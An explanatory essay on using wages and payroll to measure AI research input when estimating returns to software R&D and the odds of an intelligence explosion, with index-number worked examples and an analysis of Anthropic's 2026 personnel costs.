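# Wages and Compensation as a Measure of AI Research Input

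## Why research labor has to be measured, and where pay comes in

Economists who study innovation often measure research by what it costs, and a large part of that cost is pay. Researchers now apply this approach to artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters want to know how fast AI software improves for a given growth in research effort, so they need a measure of that effort. AI companies do not publish one, but they do leave records of how many people they employ and what they pay them, and an analyst can try to estimate the quantity of research from either.

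AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power, and they improve the software, which in this literature means model designs, training methods, data and code. If research effort on the software doubles, does the software become more or less than twice as good? Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that the software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. That conclusion depends on the number of researchers being a fair measure of effort.

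*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If reaching the same level takes half as much compute a year later, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Research input is the human and computational effort that goes into improving AI software in a given period. It includes the work of researchers and engineers, the compute they use for experiments and, increasingly, the compute AI systems use to do research work.

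### The ratio of two growth rates

The usual model of how effort becomes progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who wrote it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research input, it reads:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress goes when more people work at once, and a value below 1 means they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

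Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how the model reduces to a simple ratio. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side stays constant, so the right side must stay constant too. Growth in R^λ then has to offset exactly the drag from A^(−β). In growth rates, with g_A for efficiency and g_R for research input, this means λ × g_R = β × g_A, and so:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

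The quantity r is the returns to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that each doubling of research input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

The ratio is appealing because it requires only two growth rates, but it is a rough tool. Erdil and colleagues recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work and warn that it can mislead when λ is small. It also assumes steady growth. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress to work with, and they note that progress may have accelerated when reasoning models arrived.

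Whether r is above or below 1 matters if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. Research input then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of efficiency varies with A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and every improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the automated workforce keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

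Values of r not far above 1 would be enough to speed up progress dramatically. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in roughly a year and a half. This calculation leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and its supply stays fixed. Progress would then accelerate only if a third of r were above 1, and on all their estimates it is below 1.

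The value of r also matters now, before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI-assisted research would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable and by how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If r is 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise research effort by about 15% to meet this condition. They estimate that the actual increase since early 2025 has been at most about 9% per point. The required increase is smaller when r is higher.

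An error in measuring input carries over into these conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to triple each year and, on evidence they admit is thin, take research input to triple as well. Because growth compounds, r is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Suppose an analyst instead measures research input by the companies' payrolls. Staff and experiments still triple, but everyone also gets a raise of a third, so the payroll quadruples. If the analyst treats that as a quadrupling of research input, r comes out at ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The algorithms and the people are the same in both calculations, but overstating input growth has lowered r from the threshold to a point clearly below it.

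Published estimates are close enough to 1 for such an error to matter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists earlier central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Growth in research input is the second-largest of the six sources of uncertainty in his calculation. Knowing its true value would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress.

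### What a count of heads leaves out

Most estimates measure the growth of research labor with a count. The simplest is headcount, the number of people an organization employs. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is 0.92 divided by 0.86, where 0.86 is the yearly growth of staff at leading AI companies in log points (the change in the natural logarithm). At that rate, the workforce grows about 2.4-fold each year. For fields outside the big companies, Epoch AI counted the people who wrote relevant publications. Ho and Whitfill counted papers, partly because this gives more weight to productive researchers, who write more of them.

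A headcount is easy to understand and hard to inflate, but it treats people of different ability as equal. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models but would count the same as a first-year computer science student. A growth model built on a headcount implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

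The example shows a problem with any single number for research labor, not just headcount. If Radford counted as fifty students, the model would still imply that fifty-one students could outdo him. Choosing the weights more carefully cannot fix this, because combining workers into a single number means assuming that enough of one kind can replace another. Tadepalli responds by modeling research as a set of tasks, some of which a less capable AI cannot perform at all. He still uses staff numbers to measure the growth of research input.

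Cunningham and colleagues point out that the number of employees at an AI company may not track the number of researchers. A company that starts selling a popular product needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so its headcount can grow much faster than its research group. They ask the companies for staff numbers split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, so that each group could be counted as a separate input.

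### Pay as a weight

Without such a breakdown, pay is the obvious substitute. An employer who pays one researcher five times as much as another has judged their relative worth with money at stake and with far more knowledge of their work than an outsider has. If that judgment is sound, the higher-paid researcher should count as five times as much research labor.

Economists have done something close to this for research in general. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided American spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. In slides on the same work, Bloom and colleagues add that dividing spending by a wage has the advantage of allowing researchers to differ, since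 each counts in proportion to what they earn.

Research spending has to be divided by a wage to measure research effort. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950 and $80 million in 2000, while a scientist's salary, adjusted for inflation, rises from $20,000 to $80,000. Spending quadruples, but it would pay for 1,000 scientists in both years, so spending alone would show a fourfold increase in research effort when there was none.

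The example is harder to apply to AI because the analyst has to decide whose wage to divide by. Suppose a company doubles a researcher's salary to stop a rival from hiring her, while graduate wages in general hardly change. Dividing her salary by the general graduate wage counts her as two researchers, while dividing it by the pay of AI researchers still counts her as one. But the second method would also count her as one if pay in the field had doubled because researchers had become better at the work, and the analyst can't tell from her salary alone which has happened.

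Payroll is everything an employer spends on staff in a given period, not adjusted for inflation. Total compensation is the salary, bonus, benefits, and shares or options that one person receives. A researcher's marginal product is the extra output the company gets from having that person, with its other staff and its computers unchanged. Rent is the part of pay above the minimum needed to keep the person in the job. A researcher who would stay for $400,000 but is paid $1 million receives $600,000 in rent.

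Pay works as a weight to the extent that differences in pay match differences in marginal product. They can match even when pay includes rent, meaning pay above the minimum a researcher would accept, because her work may still be worth at least that much to the company. Pay becomes a less accurate weight when greater bargaining power or a higher company share price raises her pay but not her contribution.

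Erdil and colleagues raise a related problem with using spending to measure research input. Doubling a research budget may not double the effective research input, because heavy demand for researchers can push up their wages. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but perhaps not all, since the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If so, the wage-adjusted figure would overstate how much research input has grown.

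### Errors that cancel

Only the growth of research input enters r, so these measures don't have to get its level right. If measured input is k × R, where R is the true quantity and k is the factor by which the measure is off, then the growth rate of measured input is the growth rate of R plus the growth rate of k. A constant k doesn't affect measured growth, whether it is 0.5 or 10.

A headcount that includes salespeople therefore does not distort r as long as researchers remain a constant share of the staff. If their share falls, headcount overstates the growth of research labor and r comes out too low. Chan and colleagues observe that leaving out neighboring fields also distorts r unless labor in those fields grows at the same rate as labor in the included fields. Ho and Whitfill suspect that figures from AI companies alone have this kind of error. Academic researchers also contribute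 ideas, and their numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly, so a broader measure would show slower growth in input and a higher r.

The objection that AI researchers are overpaid counts against pay as a measure of growth in research labor only if their pay has changed relative to their marginal product. If every researcher had always earned twice their marginal product, pay would still track that growth correctly. If pay instead started equal to marginal product and rose to twice that over three years, it would overstate growth by 0.23 log points a year, about a fifth of the growth rate implied by the yearly tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume. The error in total research input would be smaller, because labor is only part of the spending.

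## How pay is turned into a quantity of labor

Payroll depends on both the quantity of labor and its price, so an analyst who uses it to measure research input has to remove the effect of price. Different methods of doing this can give very different answers for the same company in the same year. Suppose a company that employs only researchers doubles its staff in a year and raises everyone's pay, with much larger raises for senior researchers than for junior ones.

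| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 10 at $1 million | 30 at $3 million |
| Junior researchers | 90 at $0.3 million | 170 at $0.4 million |
| Headcount | 100 | 200 |
| Payroll | $37 million | $158 million |
| Average pay | $0.37 million | $0.79 million |

These are the growth factors an analyst could report for its research labor:

| Measure | Growth, year 1 to year 2 |
|---|---|
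| Headcount | 2.00 times |
| Wage-weighted labor index, year-1 wages | 2.19 times |
| Wage-weighted labor index, averaged payroll shares | 2.29 times |
| Payroll divided by junior pay | 3.20 times |
| Raw payroll | 4.27 times |

The measures differ in how much of the raises they count as extra labor.

### Payroll as it stands

The simplest method is to use the payroll unadjusted and treat its growth as growth in research labor, which here gives a factor of 158 / 37 = 4.27. This is correct only if the price of a given amount of work stayed the same. For that to be true, a senior researcher in year 2 would have to do three times as much work as a senior researcher in year 1, and a junior researcher a third more than a junior in year 1.

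Raw payroll works better for comparing firms within a period than for following one field through time. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied patenting by American firms from 1977 to 2021. They measured research input by payroll as well as by official surveys of research spending, because the surveys lean toward large manufacturers, which account for a shrinking share of patents. They tried the payroll of firms' research laboratories, of all their management and professional establishments, and of the whole firm. Their regressions include a separate term for each five-year period, which absorbs any proportional rise in wages that all firms share. The estimate therefore depends on whether a firm that expanded its payroll more than other firms also gained more patents. They found that the response of patents to research input was generally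 flat or rising over four decades, and they dispute Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas have become harder to find.

That solution can't be used to estimate the returns to AI research. Growth in research input is measured over time within a single field, so a raise that everyone in the field received stays in the figure.

Counting higher prices as more input can also make a productivity measure meaningless. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) argued that careful measurement of inputs would explain most economic growth. The economist Edward Denison objected that advances in knowledge would disappear as a source of growth if every rise in a worker's marginal product counted as more labor. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that he had misread them by adding the growth of input prices to the growth of input quantities. In the accounts they used, the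 value of output always equals the value of the inputs. If both sides include price changes, they grow at the same rate, and measured productivity is constant by definition.

An analyst who uses raw payroll for AI companies risks a milder form of this error. If better algorithms make an hour of research more valuable and researchers' pay rises as a result, the analyst will count some of that progress as additional effort and underestimate the returns to research.

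### Payroll divided by a wage

The effective researchers of Bloom and colleagues remove the general rise in pay by division:

effective researchers = research spending / skilled wage

They justify this with a growth model in which research uses equipment and materials as well as people. Write E for research spending, w for the wage and A, in this case, for the productivity of the whole economy. The model assumes that new ideas are proportional to spending, dA/dt = α × E. Dividing both sides by A, and multiplying and dividing the right side by w, gives:

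(1/A) × dA/dt = (α × w / A) × (E / w)

In the long run, wages (w) rise in step with productivity (A), so w / A is constant. The growth rate of productivity then depends only on research spending divided by the wage (E / w), which is the number of people the research budget could hire. In this model, a country that always spends 3% of its income on research therefore grows at a steady rate, even though its research spending rises every year.

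Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of graduates, which is closer to a researcher's pay than the average wage of all workers would be. Because this counts each researcher in proportion to pay, it also allows for a decline in talent as research expands. If companies hire the best researchers first and later recruits are less talented and cheaper, each later recruit adds less than one average researcher to the total. This is one of their reasons for setting λ, the exponent on research input, to 1 in their main calculations. Some economists use a lower λ partly because extra researchers may be less able, but lowering it for that reason here would count the decline in talent twice, because those researchers' lower pay already reduces the total.

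The number of effective researchers is higher than the number of actual ones because budgets also pay for equipment. Clancy considers an industry whose budget would pay for 1,000 scientists in both 1950 and 2000. If half the money goes on things other than labor, the industry employs 500 scientists in each year. The estimate is twice the actual number, but its growth rate is correct as long as labor's share of the budget stays constant.

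Bloom and colleagues applied this method to Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the skilled wage to get the number of effective researchers, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate of chip density did not change, each researcher's contribution to it fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

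The estimated increase in research input depends heavily on which firms' spending is included and how much of it. Counting only the part of each firm's budget that matched its share of semiconductor patents gave an 8-fold increase. A broader count gave 26-fold, and Intel alone gave 347-fold. Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its own growth is a poor measure of the field's growth. An analyst who traces only today's leading AI companies back to their early years risks overstating the field's growth in the same way, and using a different wage to convert spending into labor would not correct the error.

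Bloom and colleagues note that the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to college. The average graduate's income would then rise more slowly than that of a graduate of fixed ability, so dividing research spending by it would overstate growth in the number of effective researchers. They got similar results when they used income per person for the whole economy instead. The estimated number of effective researchers rose 18-fold over four decades, so even a fairly crude deflator would show a large increase.

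AI leaves much less room for error, because the relevant changes happen within a year or two and pay in the field can move far from pay elsewhere. If graduate incomes in general rise by 4% between the invented company's two years, dividing its payroll growth factor of 4.27 by 1.04 gives 4.11, so almost all of the raises are still counted as additional researchers.

Dividing payroll by a wage from inside the company removes more of the growth in payroll. Junior pay rises from $0.3 million to $0.4 million, so payroll divided by junior pay rises from 123 to 395, a factor of 3.20. Payroll itself grows by a factor of 4.27, and the difference is due entirely to the juniors' raise of one third.

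Dividing by junior pay expresses all staff in units of one junior researcher. A senior earned 3.33 times as much as a junior in year 1, so the ten seniors counted as 33 juniors. In year 2 a senior earned 7.5 times as much, so the thirty seniors counted as 225. If each senior had still counted as 3.33 juniors, the year 2 total would have been 270 instead of 395, and labor would have grown by a factor of 2.19. The difference of 125 junior equivalents comes from the rise in senior pay relative to junior pay.

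It might seem better to divide by the average pay of all the company's researchers, since that covers both grades. But average pay is itself payroll divided by headcount:

payroll / (payroll / headcount) = headcount

The company's payroll grows 4.27 times and its average pay 2.135 times. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.00, which is just the growth in the number of employees, so the pay data has added no information. Average pay rises partly because seniors are now a larger share of the staff, and dividing by it removes this shift along with the raises. Anyone with a company's total staff cost and number of employees could make this mistake without noticing. The division adds information only if the wage comes from a different source or from a group whose makeup has stayed the same.

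### Weighting each grade by its share of pay

Government statisticians avoid choosing a single wage by treating each type of worker as a separate input and using pay only to decide how much each type's growth should count. Griliches (1970), in *Notes on the Role of Education in Production Functions and Growth Accounting*, explains this with an economy of 10 unskilled workers earning 1 and 10 skilled workers earning 2. If the number of skilled workers doubles and the number of unskilled workers stays the same, headcount rises from 20 to 30, a factor of 1.5. Weighted by the original wages, labor rises from 30 to 50, a factor of about 1.67. Dividing the second factor by the first gives about 1.11, which is the growth in the average quality of a worker.

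Applied to the AI company, the same calculation gives:

(30 × $1 million + 170 × $0.3 million) / (10 × $1 million + 90 × $0.3 million) = 81 / 37 = 2.19

The result, 2.19, is higher than the 2.00 for headcount because seniors have gone from 10% to 15% of the staff, and each one counts as 3.33 juniors. The raises do not affect it, since both years use year-1 wages. It matches the earlier calculation, which also kept each senior at 3.33 juniors.

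There is no strong reason to prefer the wages of year 1. If year-2 wages are used for both years, a senior counts as 7.5 juniors and labor grows 158 / 66 = 2.39 times. Pay data alone can't show which set of wages better reflects what seniors contribute. The two results are almost the same when the years are close together and relative pay changes slowly, but here relative pay has more than doubled, so they differ noticeably.

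Jorgenson and Griliches dealt with this by letting the weights change continuously. If n_i is the number of workers in grade i and s_i is that grade's share of payroll, labor input L grows at the rate:

g_L = Σ s_i × g_n,i

In words, it is the average growth of the grades, each weighted by its current share of pay. Real data come once a year or once a quarter, so Griliches recommends averaging each share over the two periods. For yearly data the formula becomes:

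ln(L2 / L1) = Σ ½ × (s_i1 + s_i2) × ln(n_i2 / n_i1)

Seniors receive 27% of the company's payroll in year 1 and 57% in year 2, an average of 42%. Juniors average 58%. The number of seniors grows 3 times and the number of juniors 1.89 times, so:

0.42 × ln 3 + 0.58 × ln 1.89 = 0.83

Taking the exponential gives growth by a factor of 2.29, which is higher than the 2.19 at year-1 wages because the seniors' raise gives more weight to the faster-growing grade. Pay affects the index only through the weights. If both grades had doubled in size, the index would have been exactly 2.00 regardless of any change in salaries, but payroll divided by junior pay would still have more than doubled because of the seniors' raise.

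The formula with averaged shares is a Törnqvist index, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology uses for its productivity statistics. For each industry, the office divides workers into 192 groups by age (eight ranges), education (six levels), sex, and whether they are employees or self-employed. It weights the growth of each group's hours by the group's share of wages, then chains the yearly results together. The growth of this index minus the growth of total hours is the change in labor composition, the part of labor growth that comes from a shift toward higher-paid groups. In the AI company, this shift contributes a factor of 2.29 / 2.00, or about 15% more labor per head. The Bureau treats a group's higher wage as an estimate of its higher marginal product, which is much harder to defend for AI researchers than for broad groups of workers.

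For the whole economy, these adjustments are small each year but add up. Griliches calculated that rising education improved the quality of the American male labor force by about 0.8% a year from 1940 to 1967. This accounted for about a third of the economic growth that economists could not attribute to labor or capital. He did not correct for ability, so some of the higher pay of educated workers may reflect talent they had before school.

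An AI company could easily produce such an index, and Cunningham and colleagues have in effect asked for one by requesting staff numbers by seniority. Griliches notes that groups are only worth separating if their relative numbers have changed, so a few grades might be enough. He also separates hours per worker from the number of workers. If researchers at a company started working longer weeks, an index built from headcounts would miss the extra effort.

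The index depends on the grades meaning the same thing in both years. If the company gives twenty juniors a senior title and their work doesn't change, the index records twenty new seniors. If the company hires much better people into the senior grade than before, the index still counts each as one ordinary senior.

### Spending growth minus price growth

The wage-weighted index and the division by a wage are two ways of doing the same subtraction. Cunningham and colleagues set it out for all the inputs to AI research, with compute included. Total research spending is the sum over inputs of price times quantity:

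spending = Σ p_i × X_i

Spending on an input grows at the rate of its price plus the rate of its quantity. Total spending therefore grows at the average of these rates, weighted by each input's share S_i of the budget:

g_spending = Σ S_i × g_p,i + Σ S_i × g_X,i

The sum with p_i is the growth of input prices. The sum with X_i is the growth of research input, provided that budget shares are the right weights for combining people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that they are if a company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. Such a company moves money between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If researchers then take up 60% of the budget, 1% more of them adds 0.6% to research input. With those weights:

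g_R = g_spending − g_prices

The proof requires that doubling every input doubles R. This doesn't make the result less general, because R is only an index and any gains or losses from scale go into λ. The proof also requires companies to choose their inputs well. If they don't, the shares still reflect what the company believes each input is worth, which is weaker evidence but still of some use.

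At the invented company, the price of labor, computed with the same averaged shares, rises by a factor of 1.87, as seniors' pay triples and juniors' pay rises by a third. Multiplying this by the quantity index of 2.29 gives 4.30 with unrounded values, close to the actual payroll growth factor of 4.27. The two differ because the identity is exact for continuous change but only approximate for jumps this large.

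So an analyst who lacks staff numbers can get the same answer from spending, if a suitable price index exists. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf price index fits AI research, because the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. Suppose the company spends as much on compute as on staff in both years, and the price of compute falls 30%. Total spending rises 4.27-fold, as before. The quantity of compute rises 4.27 / 0.7 = 6.10-fold and the quantity of labor 2.29-fold. With half the budget going to each, research input rises 3.74-fold. Dividing all the spending by junior pay would give 3.20, and dividing it all by the price of compute would give 6.10.

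A general consumer price index would be no better, since neither AI researchers' pay nor the price of the chips they use has followed it. The deflator has to combine these two prices in the proportions in which AI companies buy researchers' labor and chips, and those proportions change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each company publish its yearly research spending with a deflator it builds itself, since only the company knows what it bought. Outsiders would have to trust that deflator, and the company would still have to determine how much of a researcher's raise is a higher price for the same labor.

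### Price and quality in the same number

A person's pay is the price of a unit of skill multiplied by the number of units that person supplies. In growth rates:

g_pay = g_price + g_skill

Pay records give only the left side of the equation, and any split between the two terms on the right fits those records equally well. More years of the same data do not help, because each year adds two more unknowns.

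The tripling of senior pay in the invented company could have happened in at least three ways, and the payroll records would be identical in each. If the seniors of year 2 are no better than those of year 1, and rival companies have bid up their pay, then the whole increase is a change in price and the wage-weighted index of 2.29 is correct. If the company now hires only seniors who contribute three times as much as its old ones did, senior labor has grown ninefold, from 10 units to 90, and the index should be 3.64. If juniors have also improved enough to justify their raise, no price has changed and the raw payroll figure of 4.27 is correct.

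Each measure therefore depends on the assumption that something stayed the same: the average skill of the staff for headcount, the skill of each grade for the wage-weighted index, and the price of skill for raw payroll. Dividing by junior pay assumes that juniors are as skilled as they were and that all skill has one price. Under these assumptions, the price of skill has risen by a third, as junior pay has, and the rest of the seniors' raise must reflect greater skill. Each senior would have to supply 2.25 times as much skill as a senior did the year before.

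Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *Explaining Rising Wage Inequality*, reject the assumption that all American workers sell the same skill in different amounts. Under that assumption, the pay gap between groups could widen only if the amounts of skill in those groups changed to match. They think this is unlikely to explain the rise in inequality since the 1960s, so in their model graduates and other workers sell different skills at separate prices. Similarly, experience in training large AI models may have become scarce while general programming skill has not. If so, we can infer little from junior pay about the price of senior researchers' knowledge.

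Their model also gives another reason why wages and prices of skill can separate. People spend part of their working time learning, and they earn nothing for that part:

earnings = price of skill × amount of skill × (1 − share of time spent learning)

When demand for skilled workers rises permanently, the price of their skill goes up. In the model, skilled workers respond by spending more time learning, because the future return is larger, and their measured wages may fall at first. The gap between measured wages and the price of skill is widest for the young, who spend the most time learning. Heckman and colleagues call it a "dangerous but widespread practice" to infer shifts in supply and demand directly from wage data. In AI research, a new graduate who accepts lower pay to work with excellent colleagues is making the same kind of investment, and the salary understates the price of the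 graduate's skill.

### Reading the price from people whose skill is constant

If some workers neither gain nor lose skill from year to year, any change in their pay must come from the price of skill. *Golden Ages*, a comparison of two labor markets, credits this idea to Heckman and colleagues. The idea relies on the standard theory of investment in skills, in which people stop learning near the end of their careers because they have little time left to benefit from it. Some theories in which workers search for better jobs, or gradually find out how well a job suits them, also predict that experience stops raising pay late in a career. Economists call this part of a career the "flat spot", and Audra Bowlus and Chris Robinson later used it to estimate separate prices of skill for workers with different levels of education.

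The method has two steps. The analyst takes workers in the flat spot and follows the same group from one year to the next, when everyone in it is a year older:

ln(pay at age a + 1 in year t + 1) − ln(pay at age a in year t) = ln(price in year t + 1) − ln(price in year t)

This gives the growth in the price of skill. Dividing everyone else's pay by that price gives the amount of skill each of them supplies. Following the same group is important because comparing this year's 58-year-olds with last year's would bring in differences between generations, such as in the quality of their schooling. *The Evolution of Prices and Quantities of Occupational Human Capital* (Suvorova, 2023) uses the method because it accounts for such differences. It uses the pay of workers approaching retirement to estimate separate prices for groups of occupations that specialize in abstract, routine and manual tasks.

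To illustrate what the method could add, suppose the ten seniors from year 1 all stay at the invented company, and their pay rises from $1 million to $1.5 million while their skill stays the same. The price of senior skill has then risen by half. For senior pay to average $3 million, the twenty new seniors must earn $3.75 million each. At the new price, each of them supplies as much skill as 2.5 of the original seniors, so senior labor has grown from 10 units to 60. With juniors as before, total labor grows 3.07 times. Treating the rise in average senior pay as all price would understate that growth at 2.29 times, and treating it as all skill would overstate it at 3.64 times.

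The flat-spot method is hard to apply to AI researchers because the flat spot comes late in a career, and nobody has spent thirty years training large language models. Older researchers in the field first learned different techniques and have to keep learning or fall behind. If they learn, their pay rises faster than the price of skill, so the method overstates price growth and understates the growth of labor. If their knowledge goes out of date, the method understates price growth and overstates the growth of labor.

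The price also has to apply to the people whose skill the analyst wants to measure. Heckman and colleagues assume that workers of different ages with the same education sell the same kind of skill, and they cite evidence that such workers substitute well for one another. This is plausible for graduates as a whole, but less so in a field where a thirty-year-old may know a training method that a sixty-year-old has never used, and where employers pay specifically for that knowledge. The narrower the skill, the fewer older workers there are whose pay the analyst can use to estimate its price.

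The method also requires pay to respond to the market each year. The ten seniors who stayed may have received only a 50% raise because they would lose shares by leaving, or because they like their colleagues. The going rate for someone equally good might have risen to the $3.75 million the new seniors earn. In that case, the new seniors are no better than the old ones, and 2.29 was the right figure.

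An assumption about how skills change over a person's career might suit AI better. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*, use one to separate the returns to skill from skill itself, without requiring successive generations to have the same spread of skill. They checked the assumption against repeated test scores of older workers and applied it to survey, tax and social security records. They estimate that returns to skills not captured by education and experience fell substantially for part of the past few decades, a period when pay differences among otherwise similar workers grew substantially. So wider pay gaps don't by themselves show that skill has become more expensive. Applying this method to AI researchers would require pay data on the same people over several years and some outside measure of their ability to replace the test scores.

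A rougher version of the idea needs less data. The pay of experienced software engineers outside the AI companies, who are numerous, could serve as a price for general technical skill. If the price of AI research skill has risen at least as fast as this general price, dividing AI payrolls by the general price gives an upper limit on the growth of research labor. The wage-weighted index gives a lower limit, as long as the people in each grade are on average no worse than before. That condition may not hold at a company that doubles its research staff in a year, since it has to hire from further down its list of candidates.

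## What the records of AI researchers' pay contain

Few AI companies publish staff numbers and pay by grade, or even a separate payroll figure for research staff. Analysts have to piece these figures together from records that companies and governments produce for other purposes, such as selling shares or granting visas.

### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed recent figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the financial statements in the first version ended in June. An amendment on November 2 added unaudited figures for the third quarter.

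Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That implies about $540 million for the first half of 2025. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article, gives just over $1.7 billion for the third quarter and $4.8 billion for the first nine months.

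These press figures are consistent with each other. The first half and the third quarter add up to about $4.85 billion. IT之家 puts personnel costs at 15% of revenue over the nine months, which fits the revenue of $33.24 billion reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). But all of the figures come from the same filing, so their agreement is evidence only that they were copied accurately.

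In 2023, Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue on staff. The ratio of staff spending to revenue later fell to 15% because sales grew, so an analyst cannot infer from the fall whether research labor became cheaper.

Most of Anthropic's personnel cost is in shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation for the third quarter, or 63% of the total. The other $0.6 billion or so covers wages, bonuses, benefits and the employer's payroll taxes, which staff never receive. In the first half, stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, so it must have been at least 60% of personnel cost for that period. Cash compensation rose by only $510 million. Anthropic attributed both increases to its larger workforce, but the cost of share awards also depends on the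 shares' value when the company grants them.

A payroll total can depend heavily on which costs an analyst counts as pay. Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter for a program that matches donations. These charges exceed the quarter's entire personnel cost, so that figure can't include them. An analyst who counted donation matching as a staff benefit would more than double the quarter's payroll, even though the charges paid for no additional research.

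The reported personnel cost is also for the whole company, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and the press reports do not separate researchers from them. American companies commonly publish a total for research and development, but that total can combine salaries with the cost of computing. A new US accounting rule requires public companies to disclose how much employee compensation each main expense line contains, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. For a company with a research and development line, this would give a payroll for research staff, though still without a breakdown by grade.

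Even a complete research payroll would leave out the work that AI systems do. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites a disclosure that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the value of that use passed the company's monthly personnel cost excluding shares, which averaged at most $210 million in the first half of the year. An analyst can't simply add this figure to payroll, because Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model and some of the use was presumably not for research. But payroll alone would leave out an input that was growing much faster than the staff.

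### The date of the headcount

Kabir calculates that the average Anthropic employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter, dividing a cost of $1.7 billion by three months and by the 5,300 staff employed on September 30, the last day of the quarter. But many of the 5,300 had joined during the quarter and drawn only a few weeks' pay. The cost should be divided by the average number of employees over the quarter, which was lower.

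The average can be estimated from the staff numbers in EconoTimes, which are about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026. If the workforce grew at a steady rate over those 21 months, it grew by about 8.6% a month. Anthropic would then have had about 2,530 employees at the start of 2026 and 4,140 at the end of June. With steady growth, the average over a period is:

average headcount = (end − start) / ln(end / start)

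For the third quarter, this gives (5,300 − 4,140) / ln(5,300 / 4,140), or about 4,700 people. For the first nine months it gives about 3,740. The cost per employee, converted to a yearly rate, then depends on the headcount as follows:

| Headcount used | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the period | $1.28 million | $1.21 million |
| Average over the period | $1.45 million | $1.71 million |
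| First day of the period | $1.64 million | $2.53 million |

Over nine months, the choice of date more than doubles the result and can reverse the apparent trend. With last-day headcounts, an employee seems to have cost slightly more in the third quarter than over the nine months as a whole, but with average headcounts, about 15% less. The drop could reflect unusually large share costs that Anthropic recorded earlier in the year, or cheaper hires in the summer, rather than pay cuts. It could also be an artifact of assuming steady growth.

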